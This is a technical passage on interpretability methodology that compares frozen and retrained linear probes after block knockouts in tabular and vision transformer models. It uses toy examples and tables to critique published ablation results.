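The second coordinate doesn't help predict $y$, and all four combinations of $y$ and $n$ are equally common, so logistic regression gives that coordinate a weight of zero. The offset is also zero by symmetry, and the weight on the first coordinate is positive, so the probe predicts $+1$ when the first coordinate is positive. Its clean accuracy is 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

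Swapping the coordinates gives $(n, 2y)$. The frozen probe still reads the first coordinate, which now contains only noise. It predicts the sign of $n$, which matches $y$ half the time, so it scores 0.5. A retrained probe puts its weight on the second coordinate and scores 1, so the frozen probe's whole drop is due to the information about $y$ having moved.

If the knockout had reversed the sign instead, giving $(-2y, n)$, the frozen probe would get every example wrong and score 0. A frozen score far below chance therefore shows that the label is still present.

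In the **offset** case, $(2y+3, n)$, the first coordinate is 5 when $y = 1$ and 1 when $y = -1$. Both are positive, so the frozen probe always predicts $+1$ and scores 0.5. A retrained probe moves its threshold from 0 to 3 and scores 1. These scores match those for the swap, even though the offset does not change the direction that carries the label.

The AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, can distinguish these cases. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. For the frozen probe, it is 0.5 after the swap but 1 after the offset, since 5 is still larger than 1.

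Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found offset-like failures in practice. They set a probe for harmful prompts to flag about 1% of harmless ones, then updated the language model underneath it. In the worst of 18 tests the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any test where the rate had at least doubled or halved. (A pure offset would leave the AUROC exactly unchanged. Shire and Kim needed the change in the spread of the scores as well as the shift to explain their results.)

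The offset also shows that the size of the gap does not measure how far the activations have moved. If the shift is $c$ instead of 3, the frozen probe stays perfect as long as $c$ is between $-2$ and 2, and beyond that range it scores 0.5 whether $c$ is 3 or 300. Rotations can also leave the frozen probe's score almost unchanged. Tsatsos found that further training had turned the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, but the original probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on prompts from the benchmark it was fitted on.

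**Erasure** leaves $(0, n)$. The coordinate the frozen probe reads is now 0 for every example, so the probe always makes the same guess and scores 0.5. The retrained probe can use only $n$, which is independent of $y$, so it also scores 0.5 on new examples, and no other decoder could do better.

The **nonlinear code** is $(yn, n)$. Multiplying the coordinates fully recovers the label, because $n^2 = 1$ and so $yn \cdot n = y$. The frozen probe predicts the sign of $yn$, which is correct only when $n = 1$, so it scores 0.5.

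The retrained probe also fails. At zero weights and zero offset, the gradient of the logistic loss is proportional to the averages of $y \cdot yn$, $y \cdot n$ and $y$. The first equals the average of $n$, and all three are zero. Since the loss is convex, zero weights and zero offset minimize it, so the best logistic regression ignores both coordinates. A penalty on large weights doesn't change this. The fitted probe gives each class a probability of one half for every example.

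A line could do somewhat better. The rule "predict $+1$ only if both coordinates are positive" is right on three of the four combinations, and a line can implement it, but logistic regression minimises log loss and not the number of errors. A later block could recover the label completely, since

$$y = |h_1 + h_2| - 1,$$

and an MLP can compute the absolute value with two hidden units. So a label that both probes miss may still be available to the network.

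| Altered activations | Frozen | Retrained | Clean − retrained | Retrained − frozen | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap $(n, 2y)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Offset $(2y+3, n)$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Erasure $(0, n)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Nonlinear code $(yn, n)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 bits |

Erasure and the nonlinear code give identical scores, although erasure destroys the label and the nonlinear code preserves it. The label can correctly be called "no longer linearly readable" in both cases, but "lost" only after erasure.

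The two parts of the drop also depend on each other. If a knockout erases the label and also swaps the coordinates, leaving $(n, 0)$, both probes score 0.5, as they did for $(0, n)$, and the "moved" part is zero despite the swap. The "moved" part can reflect a change of coordinates only for information that the retrained probe can still read.

### What each pattern of scores suggests

Real scores usually fall between these extremes, but the same patterns appear.

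| Frozen score | Retrained score | Likely reading | Other possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near clean | Near clean | The direction that the probe reads still carries the label | Large changes in other directions |
| Near baseline | Near clean | The label is linearly readable in different coordinates | The new probe relies on a different source of the label |
| Well below baseline | Near clean | The direction has reversed, or class labels have traded places | A large offset towards a rare class |
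| Near baseline | Between baseline and clean | Part of the label is linearly readable in different coordinates | All of it is, but there are too few rows to fit the new probe well |
| Near baseline | Near baseline | The label is no longer linearly readable | It remains in a nonlinear code, or there are too few rows to find it |
| Above retrained | Below frozen | The new probe fits poorly or does not generalise | Chance, if the test set is small |

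High scores on both probes are limited evidence that the network is undisturbed. A probe's output depends only on the activation's component along its weight vector, so, as Tsatsos notes, movement perpendicular to that vector doesn't affect it. In the example, changing the activations to $(2y, 50n)$ leaves both probes at 1, but a later block that uses the second coordinate would receive an input 50 times larger than usual.

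### Why a probe right after a skipped block adds nothing

Where the researcher reads the activations also matters. Suppose they skip the whole of block $k$. The earlier blocks run as before, so the vectors that arrive at block $k$ are the usual $h_{k-1}$. Skipping the block passes them on unchanged:

$$\tilde h_k = \tilde h_{k-1} = h_{k-1}$$

A probe retrained on $\tilde h_k$ therefore sees exactly the vectors and labels that the clean probe of layer $k-1$ saw. With the same fitting procedure, it is the same probe with the same score. The first part of the drop becomes

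$$A_{\text{clean}}(k) - A_{\text{retrained}}(k) = A_{\text{clean}}(k) - A_{\text{clean}}(k-1),$$

which anyone can calculate from the intact model's layer-by-layer scores without running a knockout.

In TabPFNv2 the clean score is 0.467 after block 8 and 0.780 after block 9. If a researcher skips block 9, the stream stays as it was after block 8, so a probe retrained right after the skipped block must score 0.467. The identity would then count the 31.3-point difference as "lost", although the skip removed nothing from the stream and the difference measures what block 9 normally makes readable.

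Only the frozen score is new here, since it comes from applying layer $k$'s probe to the activations of layer $k-1$. Biloš and colleagues report a frozen-probe score of 0.451 after block 9 when they knock that block out. If they skipped the whole block, the retrained and frozen scores would differ by just 1.6 points.

It isn't clear whether they removed the whole block or only its MLP. Their appendix describes zeroing the block, while the main text attributes the corresponding result for block 0 to skipping only the MLP. The retrained results are explicitly about the MLP, and the skipped-block identity makes that description plausible. Skipping all of block 9 would lower a retrained probe's score by 31.3 points on the 49 datasets, far more than the 6.3 points they report on their 11. The main text's claim that removing block 9 only slightly reduces a retrained probe's score therefore most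 likely means that the MLP contributes little to linear readability once the block's attention has run.

A similar identity holds when only the MLP is removed. The stream after the block is then $h_{k-1} + A(h_{k-1})$, which the intact model computes between the attention and the MLP. A probe retrained on this stream is therefore a clean probe of that midpoint. Removing only the attention gives $h_{k-1} + M(h_{k-1})$, which the intact model never computes.

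Substituting the block's mean output adds the same constant to every vector. A retrained probe can absorb this constant in its offset $b$ if the penalty applies only to the weights, so it again scores the same as the clean probe of layer $k-1$. The frozen probe can't adjust, so its score may differ between skipping the block and substituting its mean. This difference shows how much of the frozen probe's failure comes from the missing constant.

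After a full skip, a retrained probe gives a new measurement only if it reads the stream at least one block further on. Block $k+1$ then processes $h_{k-1}$, an input it never receives in the intact model, and the probe reads the result. The clean score of layer $k-1$ is still a useful comparison. If the retrained probe only matches that score several blocks later, the blocks in between may have carried the old information along without making more of it readable. After the last block, only the model's own output stage is left to read.

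These identities hold only if the software saves the stream at the intended point. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that a block in Mamba, a non-transformer sequence model, returns its own output and the running stream separately. Saving only the returned stream gives the activations from one block too early. These differed from the correct ones by 31% in relative size in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end. After a knockout of block $k$, this mistake would make the frozen score at layer $k$ exactly equal the clean score, because the stream before the block is the same in both runs.

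### How a retrained probe can score below a frozen one

A retrained probe has the advantage of having seen the altered activations, so one might expect it to score at least as high as the frozen probe. On the fitting set, there is a sense in which it must. Fitting minimises an objective of the form

$$J(W, b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(W, b) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log loss on row $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The frozen probe's $W$ and $b$ are one possible choice, so the minimum can't be worse than theirs. But the guarantee covers the penalised loss on the fitting rows, and the reported score is accuracy on the test rows.

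Small samples are one way for the two to come apart. Suppose that activations have $d$ coordinates with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, and that the label shifts the first coordinate by $+\delta$ or $-\delta$. A simple linear probe uses half the difference between the two class means as its weight vector. If the shift is $\delta_{\text{fit}}$ in the activations used for fitting and $\delta_{\text{test}}$ in those used for scoring, its accuracy is approximately

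$$\Phi\left(\frac{\delta_{\text{test}}\, \delta_{\text{fit}}}{\sqrt{\delta_{\text{fit}}^2 + d/N}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $d/N$ comes from noise in the estimated weights.

In this example, $d = 192$, the width of TabPFNv2, and $N = 96$, the number of fitting rows left for the iris dataset when Biloš and colleagues hold out a fifth of its 120 context rows. The knockout weakens the label's signal from $\delta = 5$ to $\delta = 1$ without changing its direction. The clean probe is almost perfect. The frozen probe, fitted while the signal was strong, scores 0.83. The retrained probe, fitted to the weakened activations, scores 0.72. The "moved" part is therefore −11 points and the "lost" part is 28, although nothing moved. With 10,000 fitting rows, both probes would score 0.84.

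The test set also adds noise. Holding out a fifth of iris's context rows gives only 24 rows for scoring, so one row changes accuracy by about 4 percentage points. A small negative gap on one dataset may therefore be noise, though an average over many datasets and seeds is much steadier.

The penalty on large weights can also lower a retrained probe's accuracy. Suppose the knockout turns $(2y, n)$ into $(0.02y, 5v)$, where $v$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with $y$ on 75% of the rows. The frozen probe ignores the second coordinate and still classifies every row correctly, because $0.02y$ has the same sign as $y$. The retrained probe would need a very large weight to use such a small coordinate. With 100 balanced rows and the penalty that Biloš and colleagues use ($C = 1$ in the usual software), it gives the first coordinate a weight of about 0.75, which changes the probe's score by only 0.015.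 It therefore relies on the second coordinate and classifies only 75% of the rows correctly. Standardising the altered activations before fitting would remove this problem.

A third cause is a shift between the rows used for fitting and those used for testing. In-context tabular models have this shift built in because only context rows carry their own labels, as *TabOmics* (2026) notes for a model other than TabPFNv2. TabPFNv2 gives query rows a dummy label, such as the average of the training labels. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (Ye, Liu and Chao, 2025) found that the model's vectors for context rows and query rows are not comparable.

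This can produce a negative gap. Suppose a knockout weakens the class information the model has computed from the features but leaves the copy of each context row's own label intact. A probe retrained on context rows will rely more on the copied label, which is useless on query rows. The frozen probe, fitted when the computed information was strong, may rely less on the copy and so do better on query rows.

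Ye and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the labelled rows into folds. They pass each fold through the model as if its labels were unknown, with the remaining folds as context, so every vector comes from a row in the query role. A linear model fitted to these vectors was about as accurate as TabPFNv2. The probes of Biloš and colleagues scored only 0.602 after the last block. The two studies used different datasets, but the contrast supports the suspicion that the choice of rows lowered the scores of Biloš and colleagues.

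A more ordinary shift can have the same effect. In one of Tsatsos's comparisons, a new probe beat the transferred one on the benchmark used for fitting but did worse on prompts from other sources (0.735 against 0.763 AUROC).

Finally, the new probe may have had a worse fitting procedure. Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, compared probes on two versions of models that detect seizures in brain recordings. Under a fixed recipe of ten passes through the data, two comparisons showed differences of about 21 points. The differences shrank when both probes got the same search over 30 settings and up to 500 passes. Unequal fitting also distorts the "lost" part of the drop, because that part compares two separately fitted probes.

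Scoring both probes on the fitting rows helps narrow down the cause of a negative gap. If the retrained probe has the worse penalised loss on those rows, the optimiser stopped too early. If it has the better loss but lower accuracy there, the penalty or the choice of loss is responsible. If it does better on both measures on the fitting rows but worse on the test rows, the cause is a small sample or a shift between the fitting and test rows. Adding fitting rows from the same source would fix only the small sample.

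## Whether a retrained probe shows that information survived

When a retrained probe scores well on altered activations, researchers usually conclude that the knockout left the information in the network. They tend to conclude that the information is lost when the probe scores badly, but both conclusions depend on what "lost" means.

### Three meanings of "lost"

Information about a label can be lost in three senses. In the strictest sense, no decoder could recover it from the altered activations, so $H(y \mid \tilde h) = H(y)$. In a weaker sense, no linear decoder can do better than guessing the most common class. In the third sense, the model's later blocks, with their existing weights, cannot use the information to produce the right answer.

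If no decoder can recover the label from everything the later blocks receive, then no linear decoder can, and neither can the later blocks. No other implication between these three kinds of loss holds in general. A retrained linear probe that beats the majority baseline on new examples therefore rules out the first two kinds. A probe that doesn't beat it is evidence only that the label is not linearly readable. Neither result shows whether the model can still use the information.

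*How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of information that a retrained probe can read but the model can't use properly. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, here in a 14 × 14 grid, and treats each patch as a token. Some of these models learn a vector for each grid position and add it to the patch's activations before the first block. Mannes and colleagues shuffled these vectors among the positions. In one model, a linear probe fitted to the altered activations still identified the patches' positions with 100% accuracy, because each position still had a unique vector. But the model's accuracy at classifying images fell from 81.2% to 28.5%, close to the 24.9% it reached with no position vectors. The later blocks presumably still treated each vector as marking its original position.

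In models that learn from tables, a single knockout is unlikely to destroy class information in the strictest sense. The residual stream can carry a row's features past the removed block, and the features alone predict the labels fairly well. On the 49 datasets of Biloš and colleagues, a classifier that looks up the five most similar rows in the raw table scores 0.772, almost the same as a clean probe after block 9 of TabPFNv2 (0.780). Unless the later blocks erase the features, a good enough decoder could recover most of the labels no matter what the removed block did. So "class information survives" is a weak claim unless it means that some of the class structure computed by the model survived.

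### The case for a coordinate frame in TabPFNv2

Biloš and colleagues make the stronger claim about TabPFNv2. They froze the clean probes and applied them after removing block 0 or block 9, with these mean accuracies on the 49 datasets, where the majority baseline is 0.499:

| Probe after block | Clean | Without block 0 | Without block 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.307 | 0.292 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0.446 | 0.415 | 0.446 |
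| 5 | 0.445 | 0.418 | 0.445 |
| 7 | 0.470 | 0.313 | 0.470 |
| 9 | 0.780 | 0.404 | 0.451 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.499 | 0.496 |
| 11 | 0.602 | 0.321 | 0.515 |

The retrained scores come from a separate test on 11 datasets, with a baseline accuracy of 0.907. By their description, Biloš and colleagues zeroed one block's MLP at a time and fitted a new probe after block 9. The mean drops, in percentage points and from largest to smallest, were:

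| MLP removed from block | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 48.1 | 20.0 | 19.6 | 8.9 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

They infer from the two tests that the blocks have different roles. Without block 0, the frozen probe after block 9 loses 37.6 points, but a retrained probe still recovers labels above chance. They conclude that the class information survives in a frame that the rest of the network cannot use, and that block 0 normally sets up the frame it can use. Without block 9, the frozen probe loses 32.9 points and the retrained probe only 6.3. They conclude that block 9 puts the information into the form that the model's readout uses.

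A change of coordinates would produce the numbers seen for block 9, but not those for block 0. If the class information had only moved, a new probe should recover much of what the frozen probe lost. For block 0, the retrained probe instead loses more (48.1 points against 37.6). These losses come from different datasets, so they can't be compared precisely. But Biloš and colleagues also mention a probe drop of about 40 points for block 0 alongside a count over all 49 datasets. If this refers to retrained probes after block 9, their score would be about 0.38, no better than the frozen score of 0.404.

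The frozen scores at earlier layers don't support the argument that block 0 sets the coordinates for everything after it either. If it did, frozen probes should begin to fail immediately, but they lose only 1.5 points right after block 0 and about 3 points after blocks 3 and 5. This isn't strong evidence against a coordinate frame, because the clean probes at these layers already score below the majority baseline, which leaves little room for the scores to fall. For the same reason, the frozen probes cannot show where the supposed mismatch begins.

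The account also leaves out blocks 5 and 6. Removing either block's MLP lowers the retrained probe's score by about 20 points, three times as much as removing block 9's. Yet a clean probe's score does not rise across these two blocks. It is 0.522 after block 4, 0.445 after block 5 and 0.460 after block 6. What their MLPs contribute becomes linearly readable only later, so a clean probe's layer-by-layer scores are a poor guide to which blocks the readable structure depends on.

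### Whether 0.426 is better than guessing

Without block 0's MLP, the retrained score is 0.907 − 0.481 = 0.426. Whether this is above chance depends on what "chance" means. Guessing uniformly among the classes would score 0.409 on average, going by the number of classes in each of the 11 datasets. (The paper lists one of them, steel-plates-fault, with two classes in one place and seven in another. With seven, the figure is 0.377.)

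But Biloš and colleagues use the majority baseline as chance, and this is higher than uniform guessing wherever the classes differ in size. In the public versions of the datasets, the largest class has 458 of the 699 rows in breast-w, 762 of 1,372 in banknote-authentication and 288 of 625 in balance-scale. If the four synthetic datasets are balanced, the majority baseline averages about 0.43 across the 11 datasets when steel-plates-fault has seven classes, and about 0.46 when it has two. A classifier could therefore do at least as well as the 0.426 score without using the activations.

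This doesn't show that the class information is gone. The drop has a standard deviation of 16.8 points across datasets, so the retrained probe may be well above the baseline on some and well below it on others. Nearly all the clean probes before block 9 also score below the majority baseline, probably because of the rows used to fit them, and the same problem could lower the retrained probe's score. A more useful test would fit the probes on rows in the query role and compare each dataset's score with its own baseline.

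### Doubts about the retrained scores

The table of retrained scores also conflicts with other parts of the paper. A probe after block 9 reads the stream before blocks 10 and 11 run, so removing their MLPs cannot affect the probe's score. Yet the table shows drops of 1.5 and 2.9 points for these blocks. Different random splits for the clean and altered probes could explain small differences, but the paper describes fixed seeds and reproducible runs.

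The baseline of 0.907 is also surprisingly high for a probe and close to what the model itself should score on these datasets. Elsewhere the paper gives TabPFNv2's own accuracy on five of them as 0.992, 0.980, 0.962, 0.851 and 0.794. The model should score about 0.5 on the dataset with random labels. The other five would then have to average 0.98 to produce a mean of 0.907, which is plausible for datasets as easy as iris and banknote-authentication. The table may therefore record the model's own accuracy after each knockout rather than a probe's.

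If so, the figures would mean that the model hardly needs the MLP in block 9 (6.3 points) and depends heavily on the one in block 0 (48.1 points). They would not show whether a new probe could read the altered activations, and the argument for a coordinate frame in TabPFNv2 would lose its main support.

This interpretation also has a problem. In a separate experiment on ten datasets, Biloš and colleagues report that zeroing the MLP of any single block lowers the model's accuracy from 0.874 to 0.415. That result is incompatible with a loss of 0.3 points for block 1, and hard to reconcile with their statement that single-block knockouts have little effect at almost every layer.

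If both tables are instead correct as labelled, the clearest cases of surviving but unusable information are blocks 1 to 4, where a new probe loses at most 1.6 points and the model loses about 46. Block 0 is the least clear case, because the new probe fails along with the model. On this reading, the numbers support a general mismatch between blocks but not the special role given to block 0.

The two tests may also have removed different parts of the model, whole blocks in the frozen test and only MLPs in the retrained one. A proper comparison of frozen and retrained probes requires both scores for the same removal on the same datasets, which the paper doesn't give for TabPFNv2.

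There is better evidence that the model cannot do its task without block 0. On ten datasets, removing it lowered the model's accuracy from 0.874 to 0.443. In the version of TabPFNv2 that predicts numbers, removing the block lowered the mean $R^2$ from 0.789 to −0.063, which is slightly worse than always predicting the average. This is loss in the third sense, but it doesn't settle whether information was lost in the other two.

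A knockout that disables block 9's attention may leave the model's answer not yet computed, rather than lost or moved to different coordinates. This attention is very concentrated, with the largest weight averaging 0.925. Biloš and colleagues summed the context rows' labels, weighted by this attention, and the resulting vote was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the model. This suggests that block 9 brings the labels of similar context rows into each query row. Before that, the query's features and the context labels are in different rows, and a probe that reads one row at a time cannot combine them.

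### Regression probes that fail on the intact model

TabICLv2 also has a version that predicts numbers. Biloš and colleagues tested it on ten datasets with ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They scored the probes by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for row $i$ and $\bar y$ is the average target. Perfect predictions score 1, always predicting the average scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

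The model itself has a mean $R^2$ of 0.805. The clean probe never gets above 0.07 at any layer, and after the last block it scores −0.469. The scores at the last layer after each removal were:

| Removed | Frozen | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.469 | −0.469 |
| In-context block 0 | −0.881 | −0.006 |
| In-context block 6 | −0.692 | −0.273 |
| In-context block 11 | −0.469 | −0.469 |
| Last column-embedding block | −0.610 | −0.275 |

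Biloš and colleagues interpret the gaps for blocks 0 and 6 as evidence that a new probe can still recover most of the linearly decodable signal. But the clean probe found no such signal, and a probe would score −0.006 by predicting roughly the average for every row. Taken at face value, the scores would mean that removing block 0 added information, since the retrained probe scores 0.463 higher than the clean one.

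Overfitting is a simpler explanation. A ridge regression with a free offset cannot have a negative $R^2$ on the rows used to fit it, because zero weights and a constant prediction of the average would already score zero. A negative score on other rows means that the probe learned a pattern that does not hold there. The retrained probe's score may move closer to zero after a knockout only because the altered activations give it less to overfit.

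In another run, removing block 5 gave a frozen score of −0.626 and a retrained score of −2.81, which means the retrained probe's squared error was 3.81 times that of predicting the average. Biloš and colleagues say this result matches the others because the gap is large, but the gap has the opposite sign. When a probe fails on the intact model, a gap in either direction cannot show that information survived the removal.

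The scores for block 11 are even less informative. Removing this block reduces the model's own $R^2$ from 0.805 to −1.16, but both probes score exactly the same as before. Biloš and colleagues explain that zeroing the block restores the representation that entered it, which is what the probe was fitted on. The "last layer" probe would then read the input to block 11, so no change to that block could affect its score.

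The final activations contain information about the target, but it is not linearly readable, even without a knockout. Predicting each row's target by averaging the targets of the five rows with the most similar final activations gives an $R^2$ of 0.577. To test whether the information survives a knockout, researchers could apply this nearest-neighbour method to the altered activations and compare the resulting $R^2$ with 0.577.

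### A removal that leaves position unreadable

A low retrained score is more convincing if the clean score is high, the probe has plenty of data, and a control removal does little harm. Mannes and colleagues came much closer to meeting these conditions in four vision transformers that add position vectors only at the input.

Mannes and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations entering block 2 of each model. This network rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 3,840. In each model, 18 to 24 features responded to particular rows or columns of the image grid. They set these features to zero, ran the rest of the model, and fitted new linear probes to the input of every block. The probes had to identify each patch's position among 196, so guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. Mannes and colleagues also shuffled the contents of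 the patches so that a probe could not infer a patch's position from what the patch showed.

The table gives the accuracy of the retrained probes in percent. The control removed about as many features chosen at random.

| Model | Block 2, control | Block 2, position removed | Block 11, control | Block 11, position removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100.0 | 21.5 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| DINO | 86.0 | 3.8 | 77.2 | 5.3 |
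| AugReg | 99.8 | 28.4 | 32.9 | 4.1 |
| SAM | 100.0 | 11.3 | 88.8 | 11.7 |

The best evidence comes from DINO and SAM, where position remains easy to read through block 11 in the control, but after the removal no later probe scores more than 1.5 points above the one at block 2. In the supervised model, the low score at block 11 is weak evidence because position is hard to read there even in the intact model (8.1%). The probes also had 1,000 images of 196 patches each, far more examples than probes fitted to a small table.

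Even here, "lost" is too strong a word, because all the scores remain well above 0.5%. The autoencoder also does not reproduce the activations perfectly, and the edit discarded whatever it missed. When Mannes and colleagues added this missing part back and still removed the position features, the probe's accuracy at block 2 rose to between 57% and 93%. A lot of linearly readable position information was therefore outside the features they had identified, and the first edit made position hard to read partly by discarding that information.

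Later blocks can restore lost information only if they have another source for it. The same study tested models with rotary encoding, which supplies position information to the attention in every block. Mannes and colleagues switched off the part of this encoding that represents rows, or the part that represents columns, in blocks 0 to 5 and then switched it back on. In the two models they followed in detail, the accuracy of retrained probes for the missing coordinate fell to chance while that part was off. By block 11, across four models, probe accuracy had recovered 21 to 47% of the difference between chance and the intact score. A retrained probe at block 5 would have suggested that the row or column information was gone, although later blocks could partly rebuild it.

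A knockout in TabPFNv2 is more like the rotary case, because later blocks can still receive the table's features and labels through the residual stream. They could recompute some of the missing class structure, although *Do tabular foundation models repair themselves* found only weak evidence that later layers make up for an ablated one. A single probe after block 9 cannot show whether class structure returns, but retrained probes at several depths would.

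### Probe capacity and control tasks

A probe with hidden layers can find information that a linear probe misses, but it is harder to fit when there are few rows of data. Biloš and colleagues tried probes of increasing size on the final activations of the intact TabPFNv2, using ten datasets and one random seed. The linear probe had the highest mean accuracy, 0.719. Probes with one to four hidden layers scored 0.695, 0.591, 0.601 and 0.587. They conclude that the activations contain no additional class structure for a nonlinear probe to find.

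The scores on individual datasets suggest instead that the probes were poorly fitted. On a dataset of blood donors, where 76% of the rows belong to one class, the two largest networks scored exactly 0.240, which is what they would get by predicting the rarer class every time. On iris, the network with three hidden layers scored 0.967, while the linear probe and the other networks all scored 0.667. The model's own output stage also recovers much more information from the final activations than new probes do. A flexible probe's failure on a small table is therefore weak evidence that no decoder could succeed.

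The opposite risk is that a probe succeeds by learning something the model doesn't represent. Researchers can check for this with a control task, which keeps the activations but replaces the labels with arbitrary ones. In a vision transformer, for example, they could assign each of the 196 positions a random number from 1 to 14 and use the same assignment for every image. They would then compare a probe for these numbers with a probe for the patch's actual row, which also has 14 possible values. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

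$$S = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

If $S$ is near zero, the probe can tell positions apart, but its success does not show that the model groups them into rows. In the experiment with shuffled position vectors, for example, the probe for exact position stayed perfect even though the vectors no longer reflected the layout of the grid.

The arbitrary labels have to follow a rule that also holds for new examples. If researchers draw a new random label for every example, even a powerful probe can't predict the test labels. Such a test can reveal leaks between the fitting and test data, but not excess capacity in the probe. Mannes and colleagues fitted their row and column regressions to shuffled labels and found an $R^2$ of about zero, which is at least evidence against a leak.

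In TabPFNv2, the context rows enter the model with their labels attached, so a dataset with completely random labels would directly test the suspected reason for the low probe scores before block 9. The benchmark already includes such a dataset. Its features don't predict the labels, so a probe could beat chance on held-out context rows only by decoding the attached labels.

How much the probe's capacity matters depends on the claim. If a probe of any size reliably beats the baseline on new rows, and there is no leak, then information survived in the strict sense, because no decoder could do this with activations that contain nothing about the label. Showing that the model's own class structure survived also requires fitting the same kind of probe to the raw features of the same rows and comparing the two. If the raw-feature probe does as well as the retrained one, the retrained probe may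 have learned to classify rows from features that bypassed the missing block.

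## Whether a failed frozen probe shows that the network cannot read

After a knockout, a retrained probe may still predict the classes fairly well while the frozen probe fails. Biloš and colleagues found this in TabICLv2 when they removed the last block of its column embedder. They concluded that the class information survives, but in a frame that the in-context blocks cannot read.

The conclusion that the network cannot read the activations relies on the unstated premise that the later blocks read them in roughly the same way as the frozen probe. The model never uses the probe, so the probe's failure is evidence about the later blocks only if the changes that make the probe fail also make those blocks fail. If so, two knockouts that lower the frozen probe's accuracy equally should harm the model's performance roughly equally.

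TabPFNv2 is a poor test of this premise, because removing its block 0 ruins both the frozen probe and the model. TabICLv2 is a better test, because some of its knockouts affect the probe and the model very differently.

### Similar probe failures, very different losses

Biloš and colleagues removed six blocks of TabICLv2, one at a time, on 49 datasets with five random seeds. They applied both probes to the vectors entering the first in-context block (the "input" in the table) and to those leaving the last one (the "output").

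| Block removed | Model accuracy | Frozen, input | Retrained, input | Frozen, output | Retrained, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.864 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.859 | 0.859 |
| Column block 0 | 0.836 | 0.583 | 0.787 | 0.827 | 0.824 |
| Column block 1 | 0.849 | 0.655 | 0.806 | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| Column block 2 | 0.583 | 0.555 | 0.752 | 0.704 | 0.602 |
| In-context block 0 | 0.860 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.854 | 0.852 |
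| In-context block 5 | 0.845 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.827 |
| In-context block 11 | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.859 |

Column block 2 provides the strongest evidence for information that is present but unreadable. Removing it lowers the model's accuracy by 28.1 points and that of the frozen probe at the input by 25.7, but a retrained probe loses only 6.0. The model's accuracy without the block is 0.583, close to the 0.572 it reaches when all 12 in-context blocks use uniform attention.

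Sources disagree about which stage compresses each row into one vector. *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026), a benchmark that extracts vectors from the model, agrees with Qu and colleagues that the row stage does this, not column block 2. The probe scores also fit their account better, because if the removed block were the only route from features to row vectors, zeroing it should have left nothing for a new probe to find.

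On this account, three row blocks between the removed block and the probe process the altered vectors with their usual weights, and a probe retrained on their output still scores 0.752. So part of the network can already handle the change, and the claim that the network cannot read the altered vectors can apply only to the in-context blocks.

Column block 0 is a counterexample to the inference that the in-context blocks cannot read a frame when the frozen probe fails on it. Removing this block lowers the frozen probe from 0.812 to 0.583, and a retrained probe recovers to 0.787, but the model still scores 0.836. The frozen probe loses 22.9 points without column block 0 and 25.7 without column block 2, a similar amount, but the model loses 2.8 points in the first case and 28.1 in the second, about ten times as much. Column block 1 is a milder counterexample, since removing it lowers the frozen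 probe by 15.7 points and the model by 1.4.

Biloš and colleagues say that column blocks 0 and 1 show the same pattern as column block 2 "at much smaller magnitude". This is true of the model's accuracy, but not of the gap between the retrained and frozen probes, which is 20.4 points for block 0, 15.1 for block 1 and 19.7 for block 2. The gap that is supposed to indicate an unreadable frame is therefore largest for block 0, which the model can almost do without.

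The output scores strengthen the counterexample. With column block 0 removed, the original output probe scores 0.827, slightly more than a retrained one. The in-context blocks therefore turned vectors that the original input probe could not classify well into final vectors that the original output probe could. They must have been able to use most of the class information in the altered input.

The three in-context knockouts can't test the premise at the input, because removing a block does not affect vectors computed before it. Each knockout lowers the model's score by less than 2 points, which agrees with the finding in *Towards Understanding Layer Contributions in Tabular In-Context Learning Models* (2025) that the later layers of the original TabICL are not critical.

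The frozen probe is a much better guide to the model at the output than at the input. At the output, the six removals rank in the same order by how much they hurt the frozen probe as by how much they hurt the model. Only the model's output stage remains at that point, compared with 12 blocks at the input, so little could still read the vectors differently from the probe.

### Why the in-context blocks can succeed where the probe fails

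"Readable" always means readable by some particular reader or class of readers. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes this explicit by treating what a decoder recovers as V-information, which depends on the decoder, and not as Shannon information. For a class of readers $V$, the V-information that activations $h$ carry about a label $y$ is

$$I_V(h \to y) = H_V(y) - H_V(y \mid h), \qquad H_V(y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f(y \mid h)\right].$$

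$H_V(y \mid h)$ is the average log loss of the best reader in the class $V$, and $H_V(y)$ is the same quantity for readers that ignore $h$. If $V$ contains every possible reader, the difference $H_V(y) - H_V(y \mid h)$ is the ordinary mutual information between $h$ and $y$. A retrained linear probe estimates this difference for the class of linear readers.

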